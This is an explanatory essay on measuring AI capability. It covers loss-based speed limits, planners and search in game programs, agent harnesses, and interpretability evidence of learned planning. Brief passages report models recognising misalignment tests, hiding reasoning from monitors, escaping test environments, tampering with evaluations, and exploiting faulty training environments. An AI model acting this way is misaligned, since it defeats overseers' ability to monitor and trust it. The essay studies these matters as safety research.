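In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. He uses optimisation power to mean the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance to mean how hard further improvements are to find. Once the system starts to do the research itself, the effort may grow in proportion to its intelligence. If it does and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, with each doubling taking as long as the last. If recalcitrance also halves with each doubling, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first took five years, intelligence would become infinite after ten. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth, and note that in natural systems limits typically slow it long before that point.

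OpenAI's loss figures show how hard the equation is to apply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. More effort or a run of easier problems could explain this. Pachocki's essay attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. The acceleration may also be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of unseen code is small. Loss is also different from intelligence, so a sevenfold change in loss need not mean a sevenfold change in intelligence.

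### How a good predictor can be bad at pursuing goals

A low pretraining loss shows that a network predicts text well. To predict a beginner's chess games, it has to predict the beginner's mistakes, and if it then plays the moves it predicts, it will play like a beginner. After pretraining alone, a network may not pursue any goal consistently. If someone asks it to book a flight, it may reply with another traveller's question, because that is what often follows such a request on a travel forum.

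Two models with the same loss can also have very different abilities. Suppose a test contains 990 ordinary words and 10 chess moves. One model has an average loss of 0.80 nats on the words and 3.00 on the moves, and another has 0.82 and 1.00. Both have an overall loss of 0.822 because the moves are so rare, but the first typically gives the right move a probability of about 5 per cent, and the second gives it about 37 per cent.

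Sometimes a test can't distinguish between two models that pursue different goals. If a developer trains networks in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner, a network that heads for the cheese and one that heads for the corner will get identical scores in those mazes. To tell them apart, the developer has to move the cheese.

The published pretraining loss also can't reflect later training, because it is measured on the base model. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach the model to write working programs, solve scientific problems and carry out long tasks, which can make it much better at pursuing goals.

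### Perplexity as a speed limit

In late 2026, a policy dispute centered on how much these gaps matter. Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". No company would go beyond a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone.

Pachocki's case rests on what models have been able to do as the loss has fallen. GPT-3.5, at 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at 0.91, could reason usefully in writing. When OpenAI gave open problems in mathematics to a model at about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. Benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, but the loss has stayed informative across generations of models. It also works the same way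 whether people or AI systems do the research, which matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could find a great many improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027.

At the recent pace, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace. A limit based on perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computation, because companies could do more and more with a fixed amount of computation as training became more efficient.

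On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea of limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", but they don't set the first limit or decide who would check that companies kept to it.

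Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but finds three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main one is that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

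| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

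The timing of recent progress supports Kaplan. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss kept falling at its old, slow rate for nearly two more years, so the loss alone would not have revealed the acceleration.

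But the four models in the table differ in loss by less than 0.03, and a measure that is a poor guide to small differences can still be useful for large ones. GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open problems differ by about 0.23. The later model also benefited from several years of progress in reinforcement learning, though, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the lower loss.

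Kaplan's next objection is that companies could easily evade the limit by changing training in ways that make the reported loss worse without making the model any weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which could have a terrible loss on ordinary English and still be dangerous. They nevertheless think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development, and would be harder to game than a rule that only requires companies to write a convincing safety case.

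The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Gao and colleagues studied this problem, which now appears in commercial systems. Kaplan also cites automated tests of misalignment, in which lower scores are better. The scores fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger pretrained models do behave better, a limit that favoured small ones with heavy reinforcement learning could do harm. However, Kaplan warns that models are getting better at recognising tests, which could also lower the scores.

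OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that models with stronger pretraining are harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes that such models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning shows. According to IT之家, he proposes strengthening the monitoring models in proportion, which should still help catch specific misconduct such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation.

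Before Kaplan wrote, Pachocki had already admitted the main weakness of perplexity, which is that written reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity at all. His essay lists this as one of four problems with perplexity, and he asks for "other measurements" alongside it. Kaplan would keep the loss but add a capability index for the finished model, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants external auditors inside the companies and a delay before a new model helps to build the next one.

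The two companies disagree more about where ability comes from than about what to measure. Pachocki describes reinforcement learning as a way to "elicit" abilities the model already has from pretraining. On that view, the ability behind o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o was already present in a base model with a loss of about 0.90, and a limit on loss would eventually limit every system built on such a model. If reinforcement learning can also create abilities that the base model lacked, a limit on loss doesn't limit how well the finished system pursues goals. Kaplan's figures fit both views, because scores can rise after reinforcement learning whether or not the base model already had the ability.

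## What a hand-designed planner adds

Two systems can contain the same trained network and still differ enormously in strength, because people can run a planner around one of them. AlphaGo Zero's planner is a tree search guided by the network's move probabilities and evaluations, and Silver and colleagues give the rule by which it divides its effort. For every move, the program records how often it has explored the move and the average value of the positions it found beyond it. It next explores the move with the highest

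average value + c × probability × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where c is a constant. The average favours moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has looked ahead 100 times from the current position. The network gave move A a probability of 0.8 and move B only 0.1. A has had 79 visits with an average value of 0.50, so its total is 0.50 + 0.8 × 10/80 = 0.60. B has had 9 visits with an average value of 0.55, so its total is 0.55 + 0.1 × 10/10 = 0.65. The program therefore explores B next, although the network gave A eight times the probability. It applies the same rule to the opponent's reply, using values from the opponent's side, and to each later move in the line. If B keeps looking better, its visits will overtake A's and the program will play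 it.

### Removing the search

To find out how much the planner contributes, a tester can run the network alone, then run it with search at several budgets, and compare the results. Silver and colleagues tested the network alone by having it play its most probable move, and it reached an Elo rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the program reached 5,185. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players:

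expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

A gap of 2,130 Elo points means the network alone would win about one game in 211,000 against the full program. The paper's Methods section prints e instead of 10 in the Elo formula, but that must be a mistake, because with e a 200-point lead would mean winning 62 per cent of games, and the paper gives 75 per cent.

Nobody tested this prediction by playing 211,000 games. It relies on a chain of results against programs of intermediate strength, and on the assumption that if one player beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first will also beat the third. Smaller rating gaps are easier to test. AlphaGo Master, an earlier version rated 4,858, should lose 87 per cent of its games to AlphaGo Zero, and it lost 89 out of 100 in a match with much longer thinking times.

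The two players also used very different amounts of computation. The network alone needs one evaluation per move. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds. Five seconds at that rate would allow 20,000, though the final network was twice as deep, so the actual number was probably lower. The search therefore gained its 2,130 points with thousands of times as much computation per move. To make the comparison equal, the tester would have to put the extra computation into a larger network or more training, because the network alone can't use extra time on a move.

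### An exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a line of pieces. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaGo Zero's method on boards of up to 9 × 9, where another program, MoHex, can play perfectly. Each tenfold increase in training computation raised the rating by about 500 points, until play was perfect.

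Jones then took networks from different stages of training on the largest board and varied the search from 1 to 512 positions. Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew. Using ten times as much computation for training cut the search computation needed for a given strength by a factor of about fifteen, until the search was down to a single position.

Suppose a program needs to search 450 positions per move to reach a certain strength. With ten times as much training, it would need about 30 to play equally well, and with a hundred times as much, about 2 (assuming each position takes the same amount of computation to examine). Removing the search would badly weaken the version that examines 450 positions, so most of its strength would seem to come from the planner. The version that examines 2 would lose much less, so nearly all of its strength would seem to come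 from training. The share of strength due to training therefore can't be determined until someone specifies which version is the starting point.

Whether the exchange saves computation overall depends on how much the program will play, because training happens once and search happens at every move. Training ten times as much adds nine times the original training computation and removes fourteen fifteenths of the search computation, so it reduces the total only if the program would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times its original training computation on search. Extra training therefore makes more sense for a program that will play millions of games than for one built for a single match. Jones had expected a given amount of computation to help much more at run time than in training, because a search has to improve only the decision at hand, while training has to improve decisions in every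 position that might come up. Jones was surprised at how easily one replaced the other.

Jones measured the exchange rate between training and search only in Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similarly steady gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but this doesn't show that search would replace training computation at the same rate in those games.

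### Search stored in the weights

Even the network's 3,055 points are due in large part to search, because the network learned by imitating the moves that search selected over 29 million games of self-play.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took this much further in chess. They collected 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without evaluating any later position.

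The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The network was weaker against other programs. In the researchers' tournament, it was rated 2,299, and the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data was rated 2,711. With that gap, the network would score about 9 per cent against that version of Stockfish.

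It also had trouble finishing won games. When several moves looked certain to win, it could switch from one winning plan to another and make no progress. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, which reintroduced a little search. They acknowledge that the later networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which were designed for playing strength, beat theirs at a similar size and with less computation. But according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), the strongest engine that year was Stockfish 17, which still uses search.

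Those 8,864 days of computation can be counted as search, because of how it found the good moves, or as training, because of when it took place. Whether the network has also learned to search internally is a separate question.

### Why the contributions don't simply add

Suppose four programs play the same opponent and win these shares of their games:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
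| Weak network | 20% | 50% |
| Strong network | 80% | 94% |

Search adds 30 percentage points to the weak network and 14 to the strong one. The improvement from the worst program to the best is 74 points. Search accounts for 41 per cent of that improvement if a developer adds it before improving the network, and 19 per cent if they add it afterwards. Averaging the two percentages would give a single figure, but the choice to average them is only a convention.

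Measuring by win rate causes part of the trouble, because a program that already wins 80 per cent of its games has little room to improve. On the Elo scale, search adds about 240 points to either network, and the better network adds about 480 points with or without search, so the two contributions add up. These numbers are invented, though, and real contributions might not add up even on the Elo scale.

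Ruoss and colleagues' tournament included two other programs, each with and without search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, was rated 1,777 when it played its network's most probable move and 2,470 with 400 simulations. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same design with a stronger network, was rated 2,292 without search and 2,858 with it. Search therefore added 693 points to AlphaZero and 566 to Leela. Of the 1,081 points between the weakest and strongest of the four, search accounts for 64 per cent if it is added before the stronger network and 52 per cent if it is added after. It makes sense that a better network gains less, since it already plays many of the moves a search would find. But search would also add little to a useless network, because it would mostly average meaningless evaluations.

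"Without search" is also ambiguous. AlphaZero can choose moves using its evaluations of positions instead of its move probabilities, by scoring the position after each legal move and picking the best. That version was rated 1,992. Search adds only 478 points to that rating, but scoring the position after each move already involves looking one move ahead.

### Sampling and checking

People also run planners around language models. The simplest asks the model for many answers and keeps one. If each answer has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of n answers is right is

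1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that is right 5 per cent of the time would find at least one right answer in 50 attempts about 92 per cent of the time. The system benefits only if it can recognise that answer. In programming, a set of tests can help, and in mathematics a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step. Without a checker, the system might take the most common answer, which works when the wrong answers vary but fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

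Failures are rarely independent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best system solved 396 and the ten best together solved 449, so using a perfect checker to choose among all ten systems' answers would add 53. If their failures had been independent, the ten would almost certainly have solved all 500. Repeated attempts by a single model probably share even more failures.

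How much a larger budget helps depends on the task. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs that Lean can check. Increasing its tree search from two minutes to twelve hours per problem on one of Google's AI chips raised the share of problems it solved from 38.6 to 61.3 per cent in a set of olympiad number theory problems, but only from 11.2 to 13.5 per cent in combinatorics. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. With 50 chip-days per problem, this raised the two figures to 70.3 and 17.6 per cent. The system is then running gradient descent when it would normally be searching, so a tester has no clear way to separate the contribution of training from that of run-time computation.

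### Changing the program around a language model

A language model that works as an agent needs a program around it, called a harness or scaffold, which supplies instructions and tools and selects what to keep when the record of the work gets too long. Several studies have changed the harness while keeping the model fixed, and some found very large differences in scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on a programming test in a standard harness and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 69.8 and 92.3 per cent across four harnesses, while GLM-5.1 stayed between 78.1 and 79.0. Liu and colleagues found that the same model's scores on SWE-bench Verified typically varied by 15.6 percentage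 points between harnesses, and in one case by 29.8. Even the typical difference is larger than the 8.8 points that separate the thirty best entries.

But the leaderboard entries came from different teams at different times. One team submitted the same model three times in a harness of the same name, and solved 198, 277 and 314 problems. Some of the apparent effect of the harness must therefore come from tuning, later versions and luck.

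In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three widely used harnesses. They also ran the same model in the same harness again, a control that most comparisons lack. Across 45 hard programming tasks, a rerun changed the result of 13 per cent of tasks in the median case, the same share as changing the harness. Changing the model changed the result of 26 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 tasks in every harness.

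There were exceptions in both directions. On a larger set of tasks, one harness, OpenCode, scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others with the model Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it doesn't prompt a model to continue when an answer gets cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. Subtracting a fixed number of points for each harness wouldn't correct for effects like these.

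The smaller differences in this study are the best evidence about well-built harnesses, because the reruns show how much chance contributes. A badly connected harness can still lower a score sharply. Liu and Han cite one that, with the same model, scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 per cent with a full one. They also found that the choice of harness could affect cost much more than the success rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

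A score therefore belongs to the whole system at a stated budget, including the model, the harness and its tools, the number of attempts, how one is chosen, and the time or money allowed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on another test, though both estimates are rough. The paper recommends using several harnesses to judge a model. Someone judging a product can test the one combination that customers will use.

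### Teams of agents

A harness can also run many copies of a model at once. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools, instructions and computation for each. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. A team of independent agents did 70 per cent worse than a single agent at planning in a game, where each step depends on the last. Adding agents tended to worsen performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. That threshold is only a rule of thumb, since the paper's statistical model explained little more than a third of the variation in results.

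The equal budgets matter because a team usually gets more computation than one agent. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) held the number of reasoning tokens fixed on questions that require combining several facts, and single agents did as well as teams or better. They explain this with a result from information theory, which implies that an agent reading another agent's summary can't learn more about the problem from it than the full notes contained, and may learn less. Teams can still do better if a single agent makes poor use of a long record, or if the team is allowed to use more computation.

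The largest published example did spend more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, which settled one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million each. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in a form Lean could check. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, so this proof's share would be about $6.5 million.

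If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they did about as much work as one agent would in a century. So even if one agent could use the same tokens more efficiently, it couldn't have finished in time to be useful. OpenAI's staff also helped by moving agents over from other problems and giving them a solution to a related problem, which a group of nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. The staff used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups, and replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through.

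OpenAI hasn't published results for the same model with a hundred agents on this problem, or for an older model with 10,000. Without such results, nobody can tell how much the model, the organisation of the agents, the staff and the budget each contributed. The proof shows what they achieved together in 88 hours.

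## Looking for search that the network has learned

A tester can switch off a hand-designed planner and see how much worse the system performs, because the people who wrote the planner know where it is. Testers can't simply switch off search that a network has learned in training, because nobody knows in advance where it is. Before looking for it, researchers have to agree on what would count as search.

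*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* counts a network as a learned internal optimiser only if it searches for options that score well on an objective it represents. A network that gets good results without such a search doesn't qualify. The term describes the procedure that the network as a whole carries out, not a second agent inside it.

The objective inside the network may differ from the score that training improved. Training favours a network whose choices score well, but after training, those choices depend only on the network's own objective. If the two objectives favour different choices in a new situation, the network could search very skilfully for the wrong thing.

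### Why training might produce search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues explain why they expect learned search by treating optimisation power as the narrowing of a set of policies. Each bit halves the set, so if only one policy in 64 plays a game well enough, finding it takes six bits. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning the network's rules of thumb, or the trained network can supply some of them at run time by searching for a good action.

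Their simple model compares the two. Suppose the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits in total. It spends f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits whenever the network runs, and divides the rest among the situations. The number of bits for each situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, and building a search uses 200 of them but adds 10 bits in each kind of situation. With 5 kinds of situation, each gets 200 bits without the search and 170 with it, so tuning rules of thumb is better. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 bits without the search and 18 with it. The search is better once there are more than 20 kinds.

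Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications. The model probably exaggerates the advantage of search, because real situations overlap. For example, a chess network can use the same rule about protecting its king in millions of positions.

Other factors can make learned search more or less likely. A general method for solving mazes takes fewer instructions than a list of every turn in one very long maze, so training that favours short descriptions might produce search even if that were the only maze used. Training that penalises slow networks favours stored rules of thumb instead. Letting a network save intermediate results gives it more time to search, but adding a hand-designed planner around it reduces its need to. Because gradient descent works in small steps, it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.

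### Whether the inside matters

Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, questioned this kind of definition in comments on Richard Ngo's version of the risk argument. A lookup table could list the action that a searching network would take in every situation. It would behave identically, and presumably be just as dangerous, without doing any search. Ngo replied that we have to separate the causes of behaviour anyway. That seems right in practice, because no real table could cover every situation. A table that matched the network on a million test positions would have no entry for a new one, but the network could still search.

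Ben Garfinkel doubts that any principled line separates systems that search from systems that don't. His doubt is hard to dismiss, because a chess network that scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one is already comparing options, though few people would call that a search. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is notoriously difficult to define, and called the paper's definition "very mechanistic". The paper assumes that a system that searches will have coherent goals, but leaves open whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

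In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski objects that the definition leaves out a large class of powerful systems. Demski calls a process "selection" if it can try many options, find out how good each one is, and keep the best, like a program that drafts thousands of timetables and prints the best one. A "control" process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, and each choice changes what it can do next. Thermostats and plants also control things without trying out alternatives, and a plant can achieve complicated results in a complicated environment.

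The distinction affects measurement. In selection, the options and their scores are explicit, so an evaluator can compare the chosen option with a random one. In control, the evaluator has to work out what would have happened if the system had acted differently, which is the problem of choosing a default. A chess program does both, because it plays each game only once but tries many moves in its search. The search can only find the best move according to the program's own model. Similarly, a route planner may find the shortest route on its map and still fail because a bridge has closed.

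Goal-pursuit capability depends on how well a system controls what happens. Evidence of search inside its network may help explain that capability and predict whether it will carry over to new situations, but it can't replace measuring outcomes.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from its internal numbers. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines two terms that help in judging this kind of evidence. A plan is a sequence of future actions. Search requires the system to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and pick the best. A network could therefore represent a future move without using it, or follow a plan without comparing it with any other.

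*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network from Leela Chess Zero with its outside search turned off. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could see where it stored information. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. Each puzzle has a single winning line, which starts with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which they call the third move.

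Their first method, activation patching, compares the network's run on a puzzle with its run on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer works. The researchers copy the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. If this lowers the probability the network gives the right move, that square held information the network needed. Patching the square where the third move would land typically had an effect large enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50 per cent to 13. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's own square and the altered square, would on average have cut it only to about 37 per cent.

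The researchers also traced how this information moves between squares, which is the job of parts of the network called attention heads. One head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, cut a probability of 50 per cent to below 18 per cent in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads seem to process information about what a piece could do after the third move. Blocking those heads had an effect at least that large in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested.

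Finally, they trained a probe, a very simple model that predicts a particular fact from the network's internal numbers. It identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play.

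Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles with two lines that the network rated about equally good. Disturbing the information about the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it were comparing the two. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, though weak ones for the seventh.

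It is still unclear whether this amounts to general search. Different attention heads mattered depending on whether the line ended in checkmate and whether its moves landed on the same squares. A general search routine would presumably treat these cases more similarly. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer but ended up choosing a different one. Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles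 the network solved.

The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of these puzzles, and the later layers tended to favour safer moves. When the researchers adjusted one layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72 per cent of the puzzles. They also ran the tree search that produces Leela's training data on these positions. It put an average of 93 per cent of its visits on the winning move, so the training target didn't cause the network's mistakes.

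An observer would underestimate what the network could do after a small adjustment if they saw only its moves, and would overestimate how well it plays if they saw only its look-ahead.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network in these studies has only 1.29 million parameters. It was trained with reinforcement learning, without a planner or a model of the game, and it keeps a memory from one step to the next.

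In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict where the network would push each box. The probes were more than 90 per cent accurate up to 50 steps ahead. They then edited the network's internal numbers so that a probe would predict a different direction, and the network's action changed to match in about 49 per cent of cases. The figure rose to about 82 per cent when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any alternative direction that didn't obviously leave the box stuck. The network therefore has a plan that affects its behaviour.

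The plan also got longer and more accurate the longer the network computed. Sometimes the network walked in circles before making an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60 per cent faster during these detours than at other times. Letting it compute for six extra steps before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. But the researchers found no place where the network recorded the value of competing plans, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it wasn't searching.

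Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later reached a different conclusion in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, after working out how the network builds its plans. They found that parts of the network's memory work like maps of the board. Each map, or channel, usually stands for one direction, and a high number on a square means that a box or the player will move that way from there. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold paths. Erasing what these 59 had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 58 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by about 10 per cent. Editing the channels for box and player movements made the network take a chosen alternative action 88 per cent of the time.

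The network starts a path at each box and another at each target, and extends them square by square until they meet. A wall or other obstacle produces negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it, leaving room for an alternative. If there are two routes for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections that do this in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

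Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned internal optimisers that act as agents exist. This seems reasonable, because the network develops several partial plans, discards those that fail and selects among the rest. It is less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the numbers in the channels don't represent the length of a route. The network usually takes a short route because short routes connect first. Whether that counts as having an objective depends on where one draws the line, and Garfinkel doubts that it can be drawn.

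The method is also specific to Sokoban. The researchers strengthened the connections that extend paths, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The network can use these connections only to plan movements on a grid.

### Words chosen in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, but it might still choose a later word in advance. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by having Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet about someone grabbing a carrot. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes how representations of the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the second line, and how suppressing the one for "rabbit" led it to write something else.

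*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) sets a higher standard for planning by requiring that the future word also influence the words leading up to it. For example, someone who has decided to end a line with "rabbit" might mention hunger or a burrow earlier in the line. The researchers tested for this by altering a model's representation of the rhyme and checking how soon the new line departed from the original. In models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, this changed the words before the rhyme more than sampling another line at random did. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, it did not. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models, the smallest with a billion parameters.

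*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can find information that a model isn't using. In all three model families studied, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched the activations at that point, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme much. The other models kept referring back to the rhyming word in the first line as they wrote, so they didn't need to have chosen a rhyme in advance. Altering a rhyme's representation and patching the end of a line are different interventions, which may explain part of the disagreement between the studies.

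None of these experiments demonstrates search. "Rabbit" and "habit" may have been competing candidates, but the experiments don't show that the model predicted the result of using each word and then chose the better one.

### Reasoning that a model writes out

A language model can also search in its own text. When solving a Sokoban puzzle, it might write that pushing the left box first would block a corridor, reject the idea and try the other box. It has generated two options, predicted the outcome of one and used the prediction to choose. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's tree search, this procedure wasn't written by people. But a tester can read at least part of the search in the model's text, rather than having to find all of it in the network's internal numbers.

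Sandmann and colleagues describe the language model in such a system as a policy that guides a search through possible chains of reasoning, a view they credit to the AI researcher François Chollet. Reinforcement learning then makes successful chains more likely, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the results of its tree search. The network gradually learns to find good lines of reasoning itself.

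Written reasoning is easier to test than hidden search because a tester can shorten it, delete it or alter one step, and see whether the answer changes. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC Prize's interactive puzzles when the software preserved its reasoning between requests, which suggests that performance can depend heavily on written reasoning. The difference can't all be due to search, because saved reasoning also serves as memory. Models can also do some of their reasoning without writing it down, so removing the text may not remove all the search.

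### What broad competence proves

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models*, without looking inside the network, that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. This model consists of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

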